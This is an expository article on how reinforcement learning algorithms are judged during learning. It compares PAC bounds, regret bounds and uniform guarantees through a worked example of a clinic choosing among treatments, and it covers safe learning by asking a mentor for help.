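# Performance criteria for reinforcement learning beyond PAC and regret

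## How a learning system is judged while it learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts what it does next. Engineers have used this method for games, robots, online advertising and healthcare, and more recently for the later stages of training large language models.

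One way to judge a learning system is to train it, stop the training, and measure how well it performs. This suits a game-playing program, because losing practice games does little harm. But a program that chooses medical treatments and learns from the results has real patients from its first day, so it also matters how badly, and how often, it performs while it learns. Theorists therefore prove guarantees about the learning period, and different kinds of guarantee permit very different behavior. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) showed that an algorithm with an optimal bound on regret, one of the two usual criteria, may still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

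### Episodes, policies and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the episodic Markov decision process. An *episode* is one complete run of the task from a fresh start, such as the treatment of one patient, and lasts H steps. At each step the learner observes which of S states the task is in (such as the patient's current condition) and takes one of A actions. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the task moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state, the action and the step; "Markov" refers to this independence from earlier events. The learner does not know these probabilities and has to estimate them from its own episodes. A problem is *tabular* when it has few enough states and actions for the learner to keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair. Theorists understand the tabular case best, although a small table cannot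 describe real patients. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) remark in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state at every step. Before episode k, the learner chooses a policy based on episodes 1 to k − 1. It follows that policy for the whole episode and records what happens. The *return* of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards in one episode, meaning the average over all possible chance outcomes. The learner can't observe the return directly, because each episode gives it only one random sample of that sum.

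The *multi-armed bandit* is the special case of the process with one state and one step. The name comes from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the learner picks one of A options and sees a reward. There is nothing to plan, so a policy is just a choice of option. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the original application was the design of "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while keeping harm to the patients low.

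The running example is a clinic where patients arrive one at a time, and each patient is one episode. The clinic has three treatments, and each either works (reward 1) or does not (reward 0). The best treatment works with probability 0.70. Standard care, which the clinic used before the learner arrived, works with probability 0.65, and the worst treatment with probability 0.20. The learner does not know these probabilities at the start. The example assumes that patients are interchangeable draws from one fixed population, which is false of any real clinic but simplifies the arithmetic.

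### Why a learner must sometimes act badly

The clinic learns how a patient fared on the treatment it gave, but not how the same patient would have fared on another. Because of this partial feedback, the obvious greedy strategy of trying everything once and then always choosing the option with the best average so far can fail. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two options. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. But with probability 1/4 the better option gives 0 on its first trial, and the greedy learner never tries it again because the other option's average stays at 1/2. The same strategy would work well if every round revealed the reward of both options.

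The example clinic would do no better if it tried each treatment on one patient and then chose greedily. With probability 0.216, the best treatment fails its first patient while at least one other succeeds, and the clinic never uses the best treatment again. In about 2 percent of runs, only the worst treatment succeeds on its first patient (0.30 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.021). Every later patient then receives the worst treatment, because its average success rate stays above zero however many failures follow, while the other averages stay at zero.

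A learner has to *explore*. It must sometimes pick an option that currently looks inferior, because the poor record may be due to chance in a small sample. Some of those picks really are inferior, and whoever is in that episode gets the worse option.

Longer episodes make exploration harder. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock", a chain of states with two actions in each. The good action moves one step along the chain, the bad one ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the far end. A learner that acts at random reaches it with probability (1/2)^H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about one episode in a million. To do better, the learner must deliberately seek out states it knows little about, where it has little data to guide its choices. Sharp drops in performance are therefore common in mid-learning, when the learner starts on a new part of the state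 space (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Policy Certificates*), so more data does not reliably improve the next episode.

### One sequence of gaps, several summaries

The unit of account for all of this is the *optimality gap*. For episode k it is

Δ_k = (best possible return) − (return of the policy used in episode k).

In the clinic, the gap is 0 for a patient on the best treatment, 0.05 for a patient on standard care and 0.50 for a patient on the worst treatment. With rewards of at most 1 per step, no gap can exceed H. The clinic can't compute the gaps while the learner runs, because that requires the true success rates. A patient who recovers on the worst treatment yields a reward of 1, even though the gap for that episode is 0.50.

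A run produces a sequence of gaps Δ_1, Δ_2, Δ_3, …, and each performance criterion limits some feature of that sequence. *Regret* is the sum of the gaps over the first T episodes, R(T) = Δ_1 + … + Δ_T. In the clinic, this is the expected number of recoveries lost by not using the best treatment from the start. PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds limit N_ε, the number of episodes in an unlimited run whose gap exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. Each such episode is called an *ε-error*. Another approach is to limit every gap Δ_k, with a limit that decreases as k grows. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a criterion of this form, motivated by clinical trials, where patients should receive better treatment as the data accumulate.

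Suppose the clinic gives 20 of its first 1,000 patients the worst treatment, 300 standard care and 680 the best treatment, and gives every later patient the best. In one case, the worst treatment comes first, then standard care, then the best. In the other, the order is reversed, so patients 981 to 1,000 get the worst treatment.

| | Worst treatment first | Worst treatment last |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after 1,000 patients | 25 | 25 |
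| Number of gaps above 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| Largest gap after patient 500 | 0 | 0.50 |

The sum and the count are the same because neither depends on order. But most people would want to know why the clinic, with evidence from 980 patients, switched to a treatment that fails four times in five. Only a limit on the individual terms rules out such a switch.

No guarantee of this sort can be absolute, because a long enough run of bad luck will mislead any learner. Theorists therefore fix a *failure probability* δ in advance and prove that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee may fail for up to one clinic in twenty. Bounds are also often written in shorthand. O(√T) regret grows no faster than some constant times √T, and Õ(√T) leaves out logarithmic factors as well. This notation is useful for comparing rates of growth but can't show how many patients a particular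 clinic would need.

### Confidence intervals, optimism and elimination

Nearly every algorithm in this literature uses *confidence intervals*. After the clinic has tried one treatment on n patients, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the observed success rate is likely to be from the true rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). For δ = 0.05, that is 0.14 after 100 patients and 0.07 after 400. Halving the uncertainty takes four times the data, which is why 1/ε² appears in so many bounds. Increasing confidence takes much less additional data than increasing precision. Cutting δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises the required number of patients by a factor of only about 2.2. The formula covers one treatment at one moment, however, and a learner that uses its intervals after every patient needs somewhat wider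 ones if they are all to hold at once.

An *optimistic* algorithm scores each option by the upper end of its interval, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the observed average, and picks the option with the highest score. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, as long as the intervals are valid, the gap of the chosen option is at most the width of its interval. A bad choice is therefore possible only when the interval is wide, and the new observation narrows it. The algorithm can still assign a patient to a bad treatment fairly late. Suppose the clinic has five patients on each treatment, δ = 0.05 in the formula above, and the observed averages stay exactly at the true rates. The worst treatment then scores 0.20 + 0.61 = 0.81. The other two start with higher scores, so the next patients receive them, but each new patient narrows the interval for the treatment received and lowers its score. After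 about 160 patients on the best treatment and 75 on standard care, both scores have fallen to 0.81. Around patient 240, the worst treatment has the highest score and is chosen again.

An *elimination* algorithm keeps a list of remaining options and tries them in turn. When the upper end of one option's interval falls below the lower end of another's, it permanently removes the inferior option. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the clinic drops the worst treatment after about 30 patients on each. Telling standard care from the best treatment takes about 2,950 patients on each, roughly a hundred times as many, because the difference between them is a tenth as large. After that, every patient gets the best treatment. If an interval doesn't contain an option's true value, however, the algorithm may permanently remove the best option.

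### The budget in the example, and what a gap leaves out

The later sections use N_ε ≤ 100/ε² as the clinic's bound, with logarithms dropped. At ε = 0.1 this allows 10,000 ε-errors. The constant 100 was chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and the constants in proved bounds are larger. For a basic optimistic bandit algorithm, with reward noise of variance 1, Chen and colleagues bound the expected number of times the learner picks an option with gap Δ by 8 ln(T²/δ)/Δ² + 2. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this replaces the 100 with about 171, and that is for only one inferior option. The figure is far larger for multi-step tasks. The bound that Dann and colleagues proved in 2017 grows with SAH⁴/ε², so a task with ten states (S), five actions (A) and ten steps (H) replaces the 100 with 500,000, before any logarithms or hidden constants.

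A gap measures only a difference in *expected* reward. Three in ten patients on the best treatment fail to recover, yet the gap in each of those episodes is zero. Theorists define the gap this way to keep luck out of the assessment of the learner, but as a result it does not predict any one patient's outcome. Dann and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that high-stakes uses may call for measures of how widely outcomes vary, and they leave these to future work. The gap also depends on which outcomes the designers included in the reward. If the clinic's reward records only recovery, and the best treatment also damages some patients' kidneys, that damage does not affect the gap, the regret total or the count of errors.

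## PAC bounds and the learner that stops learning

PAC bounds come from the theory of classification, where a program learns from labelled examples and then labels new ones. In 1984 Leslie Valiant asked how many examples such a program needs before it is *probably* (with probability 1 − δ) *approximately* (to within ε) *correct*. Training ends before testing begins, so mistakes during training don't count.

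Reinforcement learning has no such boundary, because time spent improving a policy is often time not spent using it. Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), therefore counts the timesteps at which the learner's expected long-term reward is not near-optimal. Informally, these are the steps at which the learner is exploring and not exploiting. The learner acts in one unbroken chain of experience, with no simulator and no return to a start state.

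Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, gathered the known results under this definition. A timestep t counts as an error if

V(learner, s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε,

where s_t is the state at time t, V(learner, s_t) is the long-term reward to expect from the learner's behavior from there on, and V* is the best achievable from the same state. An algorithm satisfies the criterion if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of errors stays below a polynomial in the size of the task, 1/ε and 1/δ. Strehl and colleagues point out that they place no limit on when the algorithm acts poorly, or on how poorly it acts at those times. For tasks that come in episodes, theorists count episodes instead of timesteps, which gives N_ε.

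### A count of errors and a promise of a policy

Other authors use PAC to mean a different guarantee. In Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm is PAC if it outputs a policy within ε of optimal after a specified number of episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is closer to Valiant's original idea, since all the mistakes come before the algorithm outputs its policy. An early reinforcement learning algorithm by Kearns and Singh, which Kakade built on, also had to halt after a limited time and output a near-optimal policy.

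The output guarantee gives the clinic one policy that it can keep after the specified number of episodes, but every patient before then may get the worst treatment. A limit on ε-errors doesn't specify when the errors will stop. If the clinic's bound allows 10,000 errors, the clinic can't tell even after a million patients whether all 10,000 have occurred, because it never observes the gaps.

An output guarantee is easy to convert into a limit on errors. The clinic runs the algorithm for the specified number of episodes, N, and then follows the resulting policy forever, making at most N errors. Converting a limit on errors into an output guarantee takes extra data. If the limit is 10,000 errors in total, the clinic could treat 200,000 patients, record the policy used for each, and then pick one of the 200,000 recorded policies at random. At most one in twenty is bad, so the pick fails with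 probability at most 0.05, on top of the original δ.

Steier motivates PAC guarantees by remarking that a clinical trial can't keep giving patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges. Neither kind of PAC guarantee prevents this. The best rate he reports for tabular tasks is SAH³/ε² episodes, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For ten states, five actions and ten steps, with ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return), that comes to 50,000 episodes, and the output guarantee doesn't restrict what happens in any of them.

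### How R-MAX comes to ignore its data

R-MAX, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, is a simple example of a learner with a PAC bound. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried a state-action pair m times, R-MAX treats the pair as unknown and gives it a value at least as high as the true one could be. After m tries, it treats the pair as known and replaces the optimistic value with an estimate based on those tries. Like other optimistic algorithms, R-MAX follows the policy that looks best under its current values, which leads it to unknown pairs when they are within reach.

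As Strehl and colleagues stress, R-MAX bases its estimates for each state-action pair on only the first m visits to that pair and ignores later ones. Once the learner has visited every pair it keeps encountering m times, its policy stops changing.

In the example clinic, suppose the designers choose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. They want all three observed success rates to lie within 0.05 of the true rates, since the treatment with the highest observed rate is then at most 0.1 worse than the best. Hoeffding's inequality, with a third of δ for each treatment, gives

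m = ln(6/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 958.

R-MAX gives each treatment to 958 patients, 2,874 in all, then gives every later patient whichever treatment did best in that period. Only the patients on the worst treatment count as ε-errors, so R-MAX makes about 958 ε-errors, far below the 10,000 allowed.

In about 1 percent of runs, though, standard care happens to do better than the best treatment over the 958 patients given each, and the clinic then gives standard care to everyone who comes later. R-MAX has stopped updating its averages by then, so it never corrects the error. A learner that kept updating them would usually return to the best treatment as its estimate for standard care fell back towards 0.65. With ε = 0.2, the same calculation gives m = 240, and the clinic settles permanently on standard care in about one run in eight. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because a gap of 0.05 is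 within the tolerance.

### Why halting makes the proof easier

The learner discards data it could still use because of how the proof works. Each confidence interval has some chance of missing the true value, and the simplest way to bound the chance that any of them misses is to add up the individual chances. R-MAX uses three intervals in the clinic, so each may fail with probability δ/3. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 state-action pairs, and if each pair's estimates fail with probability at most 0.001, the total is at most 0.05.

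A learner that recomputes its intervals after every patient uses infinitely many of them, so any fixed failure probability per interval adds up to more than 1. Counting the failure probabilities more carefully does not solve this alone, because by the law of the iterated logarithm, an interval recomputed forever at a fixed confidence level will eventually miss the true value. Dann and colleagues note that disabling the stopping condition in existing PAC algorithms is therefore not enough, and they use wider intervals that stay valid indefinitely, which are the basis of uniform-PAC.

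Halting also helps with the rest of the argument, which Strehl and colleagues set out as a general theorem. At each timestep, the current policy has some chance of soon reaching an unknown pair. If that chance is below a small threshold, the learner will almost certainly stay among known pairs, where its estimates are accurate, and its behavior is close to optimal. Otherwise, the timestep may be an error, but the learner has at least that threshold chance of soon visiting an unknown pair. There can be at most S × A × m such visits, and dividing that number by the threshold gives roughly the limit on errors. The argument needs m to be finite, since otherwise the number of visits to unknown pairs would have no limit.

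The same device appears in Delayed Q-learning, which keeps no model of the task and stores just one value for each state-action pair, plus a few counters. It waits for m visits to a pair, averages the results, and lowers the stored value only if the drop is at least a fixed amount ε₁. The values start high and can't fall below zero, so only finitely many drops are possible. When an attempt to lower a value fails and no other value has changed in the meantime, the algorithm switches off learning for that pair until some other value changes. Strehl and colleagues say that their analysis would not hold with an infinite number of attempted updates.

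The resulting bounds can be very large. For tasks without episodes, theorists usually multiply a reward j steps ahead by γ^j, with a *discount factor* γ below 1, so that the long-term total is at most 1/(1 − γ). R-MAX then has a bound of S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) timesteps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 500 million timesteps. The same paper gives a lower bound on the number of errors any algorithm must make on some task, which grows as SA ln(S/δ)/ε². With the same values and δ = 0.05, this is about 265, before constants. The 500 million may therefore reflect the proof more than R-MAX itself, and Strehl and colleagues warn that worst-case bounds can be too conservative for practical tasks.

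Many other PAC algorithms also stop learning. In 2017 Dann and colleagues listed MBIE, MoRMax, UCRL-γ, UCFH, Delayed Q-learning and Median-PAC as methods that need to know ε in advance and eventually stop improving their policies. R-MAX also fits this description, because its designers calculate m from ε.

### The worst behavior that a PAC bound allows

To find out what a PAC bound rules out, Dann and colleagues construct an algorithm that satisfies the bound and otherwise performs as badly as possible. Fix ε and δ, and let N be the number of ε-errors that the bound allows. With probability δ, the algorithm follows the worst policy forever. The guarantee permits this, since it covers only a fraction 1 − δ of runs. In all other runs the algorithm follows the worst policy for N episodes and then switches to a policy whose gap is exactly ε. An ε-error requires a gap *above* ε, so the count stops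 at N. If the worst policy has a gap of H, the regret after T episodes (for T > N) is

R(T) = N × H + (T − N) × ε.

This grows by ε with every episode. It follows that, for any chosen ε, an algorithm can satisfy a PAC bound and still have regret proportional to T, the same rate as a learner that never improves (Theorem 2(b) of the paper).

In the example clinic, with its allowance of 10,000 errors at ε = 0.1, the first 10,000 patients may all get the worst treatment, at a cost of 0.50 each. Every later patient may get standard care, at a cost of 0.05 each. After a million patients the regret is

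10,000 × 0.50 + 990,000 × 0.05 = 5,000 + 49,500 = 54,500.

If the clinic had learned nothing and kept everyone on standard care, it would have lost 50,000. A learner can therefore satisfy the PAC guarantee and still do more harm than no learning. About nine tenths of the loss comes from the small gap that never closes, although most people would object first to giving 10,000 patients the worst treatment. Those patients could arrive at any point, since the bound does not depend on order.

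The endless small gap is realistic, even though nobody would build an algorithm that uses up its allowance on purpose. The R-MAX clinic with m = 958 loses about 530 recoveries during its trial period. In 99 runs out of 100 it loses none afterwards, but in the remaining run it loses about 50,000 more over a million patients because it has stopped using its data.

Lowering ε to 0.04 would help, because standard care would then count as an error and the clinic could use only the best treatment after its last error. But the allowance would rise to 62,500 patients, all of whom could get the worst treatment, for a total loss of up to 31,250. The designers would also have to choose ε below 0.05 before the first patient arrives, when they don't yet know that the two best treatments differ by 0.05.

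### From a PAC bound to a regret bound

A PAC bound does put some limit on regret. At most N episodes have a gap above ε, each of which costs at most H, and every other episode costs at most ε. If N = C/ε² for some constant C, then

R(T) ≤ CH/ε² + εT.

Decreasing ε increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when ε³ = 2CH/T, and both terms are then proportional to T^(2/3). The best algorithms achieve regret of order √T, which Dann and colleagues use as the standard of comparison. At a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so, ignoring constants, the converted bound is ten times worse. At a trillion episodes, it is a hundred times worse.

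Even this rate holds only when T matches ε, and the designers fix ε before the run while T keeps growing. The table shows results for the learner from the example above, which gives 10,000 patients the worst treatment and everyone else standard care. The last column would be constant if the learner's regret grew as T^(2/3).

| Patients treated (T) | Regret | Regret divided by T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
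| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10.8 |
| 180,000 | 13,500 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 54,500 | 5.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,004,500 | 23.2 |

The ratio is lowest at 180,000 patients. Before that point, the patients on the worst treatment dominate the regret, and afterwards the permanent gap does. This is the content of Theorem 2(a). A PAC bound of order 1/ε² yields a regret bound of order T^(2/3) at one particular T, of order 1/ε³, and no analysis can extract a better rate from the PAC bound alone. (In the opposite direction no conversion exists, since a regret bound implies no finite limit on ε-errors, and a finite PAC bound for small ε even conflicts with low *expected* regret.)

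### Tasks without a fresh start

So far every patient has been a new episode, and the learner's treatment of one patient had no effect on the next. The original PAC criterion was for a single unbroken run, where an action can damage everything that follows. It compares the learner with the best policy from the learner's current state, so a learner that has already put itself in a bad state is judged only against what is still achievable from there.

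*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a task called "Heaven or Hell". The learner first chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no information about which is which. If it picks Hell, all later actions are equivalent, so whatever it does is optimal for the state it is in. Under Strehl and colleagues' definition, the learner has made exactly one error, at the first timestep. Similarly, if a doctor gives a patient a drug that destroys their kidneys on day one, and no later treatment can make any difference, the criterion counts no errors in the remaining years of care.

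Counting errors relative to the best policy from the *start* would not help by itself, because the learner has to take one of the two actions with no information about either, and no algorithm can do better than guess. Theorists have to add an assumption, most commonly that every error is recoverable. Resets provide this in episodic tasks. In tasks without resets, the usual assumption is that the process is *communicating*, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. It then loses at most the time it takes to return after a mistake.

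This assumption is reasonable for a program that chooses advertisements. It is false in medicine, and the episodic model only hides the problem, because a new patient resets the learner's task but doesn't help the patient it harmed. Plaut and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

### Asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied a learner that can consult a mentor instead of learning everything by trial and error. The mentor might be a doctor who supervises a medical program. In each round, the learner sees an input, which is a list of n numbers describing the situation, and either acts or asks. If it asks, it sees what the mentor would do and does the same.

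The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe in that round, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs over all T rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret in this model is the mentor's probability minus the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

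The *total* regret should approach zero as T grows, which is far stricter than the usual aim of a small average regret. A one-in-a-thousand risk per round is small on average, but over 1,000 rounds it leaves only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The fraction of rounds in which the learner asks for help should also approach zero, since otherwise it could ask every time.

To decide when to ask, the learner must apply advice from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: using the mentor's action for situation x′ in a similar situation x changes the payoff, compared with using the mentor's action for x, by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. Their 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing spots by size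 alone would violate the assumption, and the inputs would have to encode the difference in some other way.

Local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner whose rate of asking for help approaches zero can face a problem where catastrophe is almost certain, even with a perfectly safe mentor and inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. They divide the interval into many small sections and choose which of two actions is safe separately for each. Advice about one section is useless in the others, so the learner can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

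With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections remain without advice, so the learner guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess adds an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000, because L limits how quickly payoffs can change within such narrow sections. But together, these guesses leave a chance of roughly 1 in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

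The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where catastrophe is impossible. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It normally follows a policy drawn at random according to these weights. It asks for help in a small random share of rounds. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is not close enough to any earlier one where it asked for this reason and the mentor chose that action. Learning from the answers keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each remaining mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

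However, they approach it slowly. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret bound shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If a single number describes the situation, a million rounds require about 100,000 questions. With ten numbers, which is not many for a patient, they require about 720,000, and the regret factor is still 0.52. Reducing that factor to 0.01 would take 10^42 rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning of this kind is possible in principle, but a hospital can't use it to work out how much supervision its program would need.

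Avoiding catastrophe is also not enough, since a learner that does nothing useful may be safe. The 2025 paper extends the result to ordinary rewards in a process with irreversible actions, infinitely many possible states and no resets. It measures regret by starting the learner and the mentor in the same state and letting each follow its own path. This closes the loophole in the PAC criterion, because a learner in Hell is now compared with a mentor who may be in Heaven. In the first round of "Heaven or Hell", the state is unfamiliar, so the learner asks the mentor and goes wherever the mentor goes.

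Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the learner asks for help both approach zero in this setting as well. The proof reuses the guarantee against catastrophe, treating any transition that takes the learner off the mentor's path as a catastrophe. After one such transition, the learner can lose at most the reward from the rest of the run, which is no more than T, and the probability of the transition shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying the two gives a regret bound that grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of questions grows at the same rate. With n = 10 and a million steps, the regret bound and the number of questions are each about 530,000, again before constants.

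Both papers compare the learner with its mentor, who may be far from optimal. If the mentor in the example clinic always gave standard care, the learner would too. Its regret against the mentor would be zero, but every patient would still have a gap of 0.05, as in a clinic that stopped learning too early. Plaut and colleagues cite work by Kosoy (2019) in which the learner can outperform its mentor and approach optimal reward. This requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, and designers who list a finite set of possible environments in advance.

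## Regret bounds and rare severe mistakes

A PAC bound can allow an algorithm to keep every patient on standard care forever. A regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of patients, T, rules this out, because a constant gap between standard care and the best treatment would add the same loss with every patient. But many small losses can produce the same total regret as a few large ones, and the difference matters when each loss falls on a different person.

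### Three forms of regret bound

The regret R(T) varies from run to run, because chance decides which patients recover and so affects what the learner does next. Dann and colleagues distinguish three ways of bounding it by some function F(T):

- *Expected regret*: the average of R(T) over all possible runs is at most F(T).
- *High-probability regret*: for any given T, R(T) is at most F(T) with probability at least 1 − δ.
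- *Uniform high-probability regret*: with probability at least 1 − δ, R(T) is at most F(T) for every T at once.

Suppose many clinics run the same algorithm. An average loss of 500 recoveries could mean 500 in every clinic, or 50,000 in one clinic out of a hundred and none in the others. A high-probability bound with δ = 0.05 means that at most 5 percent of clinics are over the limit after 1,000 patients, and at most 5 percent after 10,000. These may be different clinics, though, and in time every clinic might exceed the limit at some point. Under the uniform version, 95 percent of clinics never exceed it. (Neither version limits the losses in the other 5 percent, so expected regret can still grow in proportion to T.)

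### Where the √T comes from

UCB ("upper confidence bound") is the standard optimistic algorithm for bandits. Chen and colleagues prove that its expected regret is at most 8√(AT ln(T²/δ)), whatever the true success rates are. No algorithm can improve on this worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

The square root comes from balancing two cases. Suppose two treatments differ in success rate by Δ. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² patients, each of whom loses at most Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. If Δ is below 1/√T, T patients are too few to tell the treatments apart, but the loss can't exceed T × Δ, which is less than √T. The loss is therefore largest at Δ = 1/√T, where it is about √T.

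With a million patients, this hardest case is a difference of 0.001, such as success rates of 70.0 and 69.9 percent. Hardly any patient would be worse off for getting the worse treatment. The bound must still allow about 1,000 lost recoveries, and because it is the same for all success rates, it allows just as many when one treatment is much worse than the others. In the example clinic, 1,000 recoveries would be lost by giving 2,000 patients the worst treatment. With the proved constants and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 76,700, which allows 153,000 such patients. The bound keeps growing with T, so it sets no final limit on how many patients can get the worst treatment.

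Theorists call UCB a "no-regret" algorithm, which means only that the *average* regret per episode approaches zero. The total still grows.

If the success rates stay fixed while T increases, the gaps don't shrink and regret grows much more slowly. Chen and colleagues bound UCB's expected regret in this case by 10 ln(T²/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior options. For the example clinic, this bound is about 6,700 after a million patients.

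Similar results exist for multi-step tasks. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, give a lower bound on expected regret that grows as √(H³SAT), where T is the number of episodes. With ten states (S), five actions (A) and ten steps per episode (H), the bound is about 220,000 after a million episodes, ignoring constants. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that plans with an estimated model of the task. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step and T is large enough, its regret grows as H√(SAT), the best possible rate.

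"Large enough" can be very large. For the same ten-state task with δ = 0.05, even the bound for the simpler of the two UCBVI variants, which has smaller constants, falls below H × T only after more than two billion episodes. Until then the bound is useless, because no learner can lose more than H × T.

Logarithmic bounds for multi-step tasks can take even longer to become useful. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) proves regret of order √(H⁵SAT) in general, and of order H⁶SA ln⁵(SAHT)/Δ_min when the best action in each state beats the others by at least Δ_min. With Δ_min = 0.05 and constants ignored, the logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the general one only after about 10^30 episodes.

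### A learner that makes errors forever

Dann and colleagues show that a learner can satisfy any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, and still use a bad policy infinitely often (Theorem 2(c) of their paper). Let F(T) be the bound and g the bad policy's gap. Each time F grows by another g, the learner uses the bad policy for one episode. It uses the best policy in all other episodes. After T episodes it has used the bad policy at most F(T)/g times, so its regret is at most F(T). Because F grows without limit, the number of episodes with the bad policy does too.

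Suppose the learner in the example clinic gives the worst treatment to every patient whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and the best treatment to everyone else. After a million patients, 1,000 have had the worst treatment. Each of them loses 0.50, so the regret is 500. A clinic that gave 10,000 patients standard care and the rest the best treatment would also have a regret of 500, but none of its patients would have lost more than 0.05.

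The errors become rarer, and the 1,998 patients before patient 1,000,000 all get the best treatment. Patient 1,000,000 still gets the worst one, even though the clinic has already tried it on 999 people and seen about 200 of them recover. The learner exceeds the PAC allowance of 10,000 ε-errors at patient 100,020,001.

A much stricter regret bound reduces the number of errors but doesn't end them. If the regret may grow only as ln T, the same construction gives the worst treatment to patients 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on, or 27 of the first million patients and 55 of the first trillion. If the designers changed the rewards so that each use of the worst treatment counted as ten times the loss, the same bound would permit a tenth as many uses, but they would still continue indefinitely.

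This learner knows the best policy from the start and makes mistakes on purpose. The theorem therefore shows what a regret bound permits, but does not establish whether any sensible algorithm behaves this way.

### Why UCB keeps retrying bad options

UCB does, though far less often than the square-number learner. Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, study a common version in which each option's score at time t is

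(observed average) + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has tried that option. If the learner neglects an option, n stays the same while ln t keeps growing. The bonus therefore grows without limit, and sooner or later the neglected option has the highest score.

Suppose the observed averages equal the true rates and the best treatment's bonus is negligible. The clinic then retries the worst treatment when √(2 ln t / n) exceeds the gap of 0.50, which happens at about patient e^(n/8). The patient count therefore grows by about 13 percent between retries. Among a million patients, about 110 receive the worst treatment, and every tenfold increase in the total adds about 18 more.

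Fan and Glynn prove that, in general, the number of times UCB picks an inferior option, divided by ln T, approaches 2/Δ² with probability 1. Standard care has a gap of 0.05, so UCB assigns it to about 1,840 more patients for every tenfold increase in T. The factor of 2 is suited to rewards noisier than the clinic's. A smaller bonus would reduce these numbers in proportion, but they would still grow logarithmically.

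The same limit holds for Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm that has no bonus. It draws a random plausible value for each option, given the data so far, and picks the option with the highest draw. The chance of picking a bad option falls as data accumulates but never reaches zero. Fan and Glynn describe retries of bad options as the typical behavior of learners that have correctly identified the best option, so these retries are not confined to unlucky runs.

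R-MAX may permanently settle on standard care. UCB's bonus grows to prevent this, and would keep raising the best treatment's score until the clinic tried it again.

A rough calculation shows why minimizing total loss favors such checks. Suppose that after t patients there is a 1 in t chance that a treatment's poor record is a fluke, and that wrongly dropping it would add a loss of 0.50 for each of the next t patients. Never checking then has an expected loss of 0.50, the same as giving one more patient the worst treatment. The check is therefore worthwhile in terms of total loss, although one patient bears the loss from it and others benefit.

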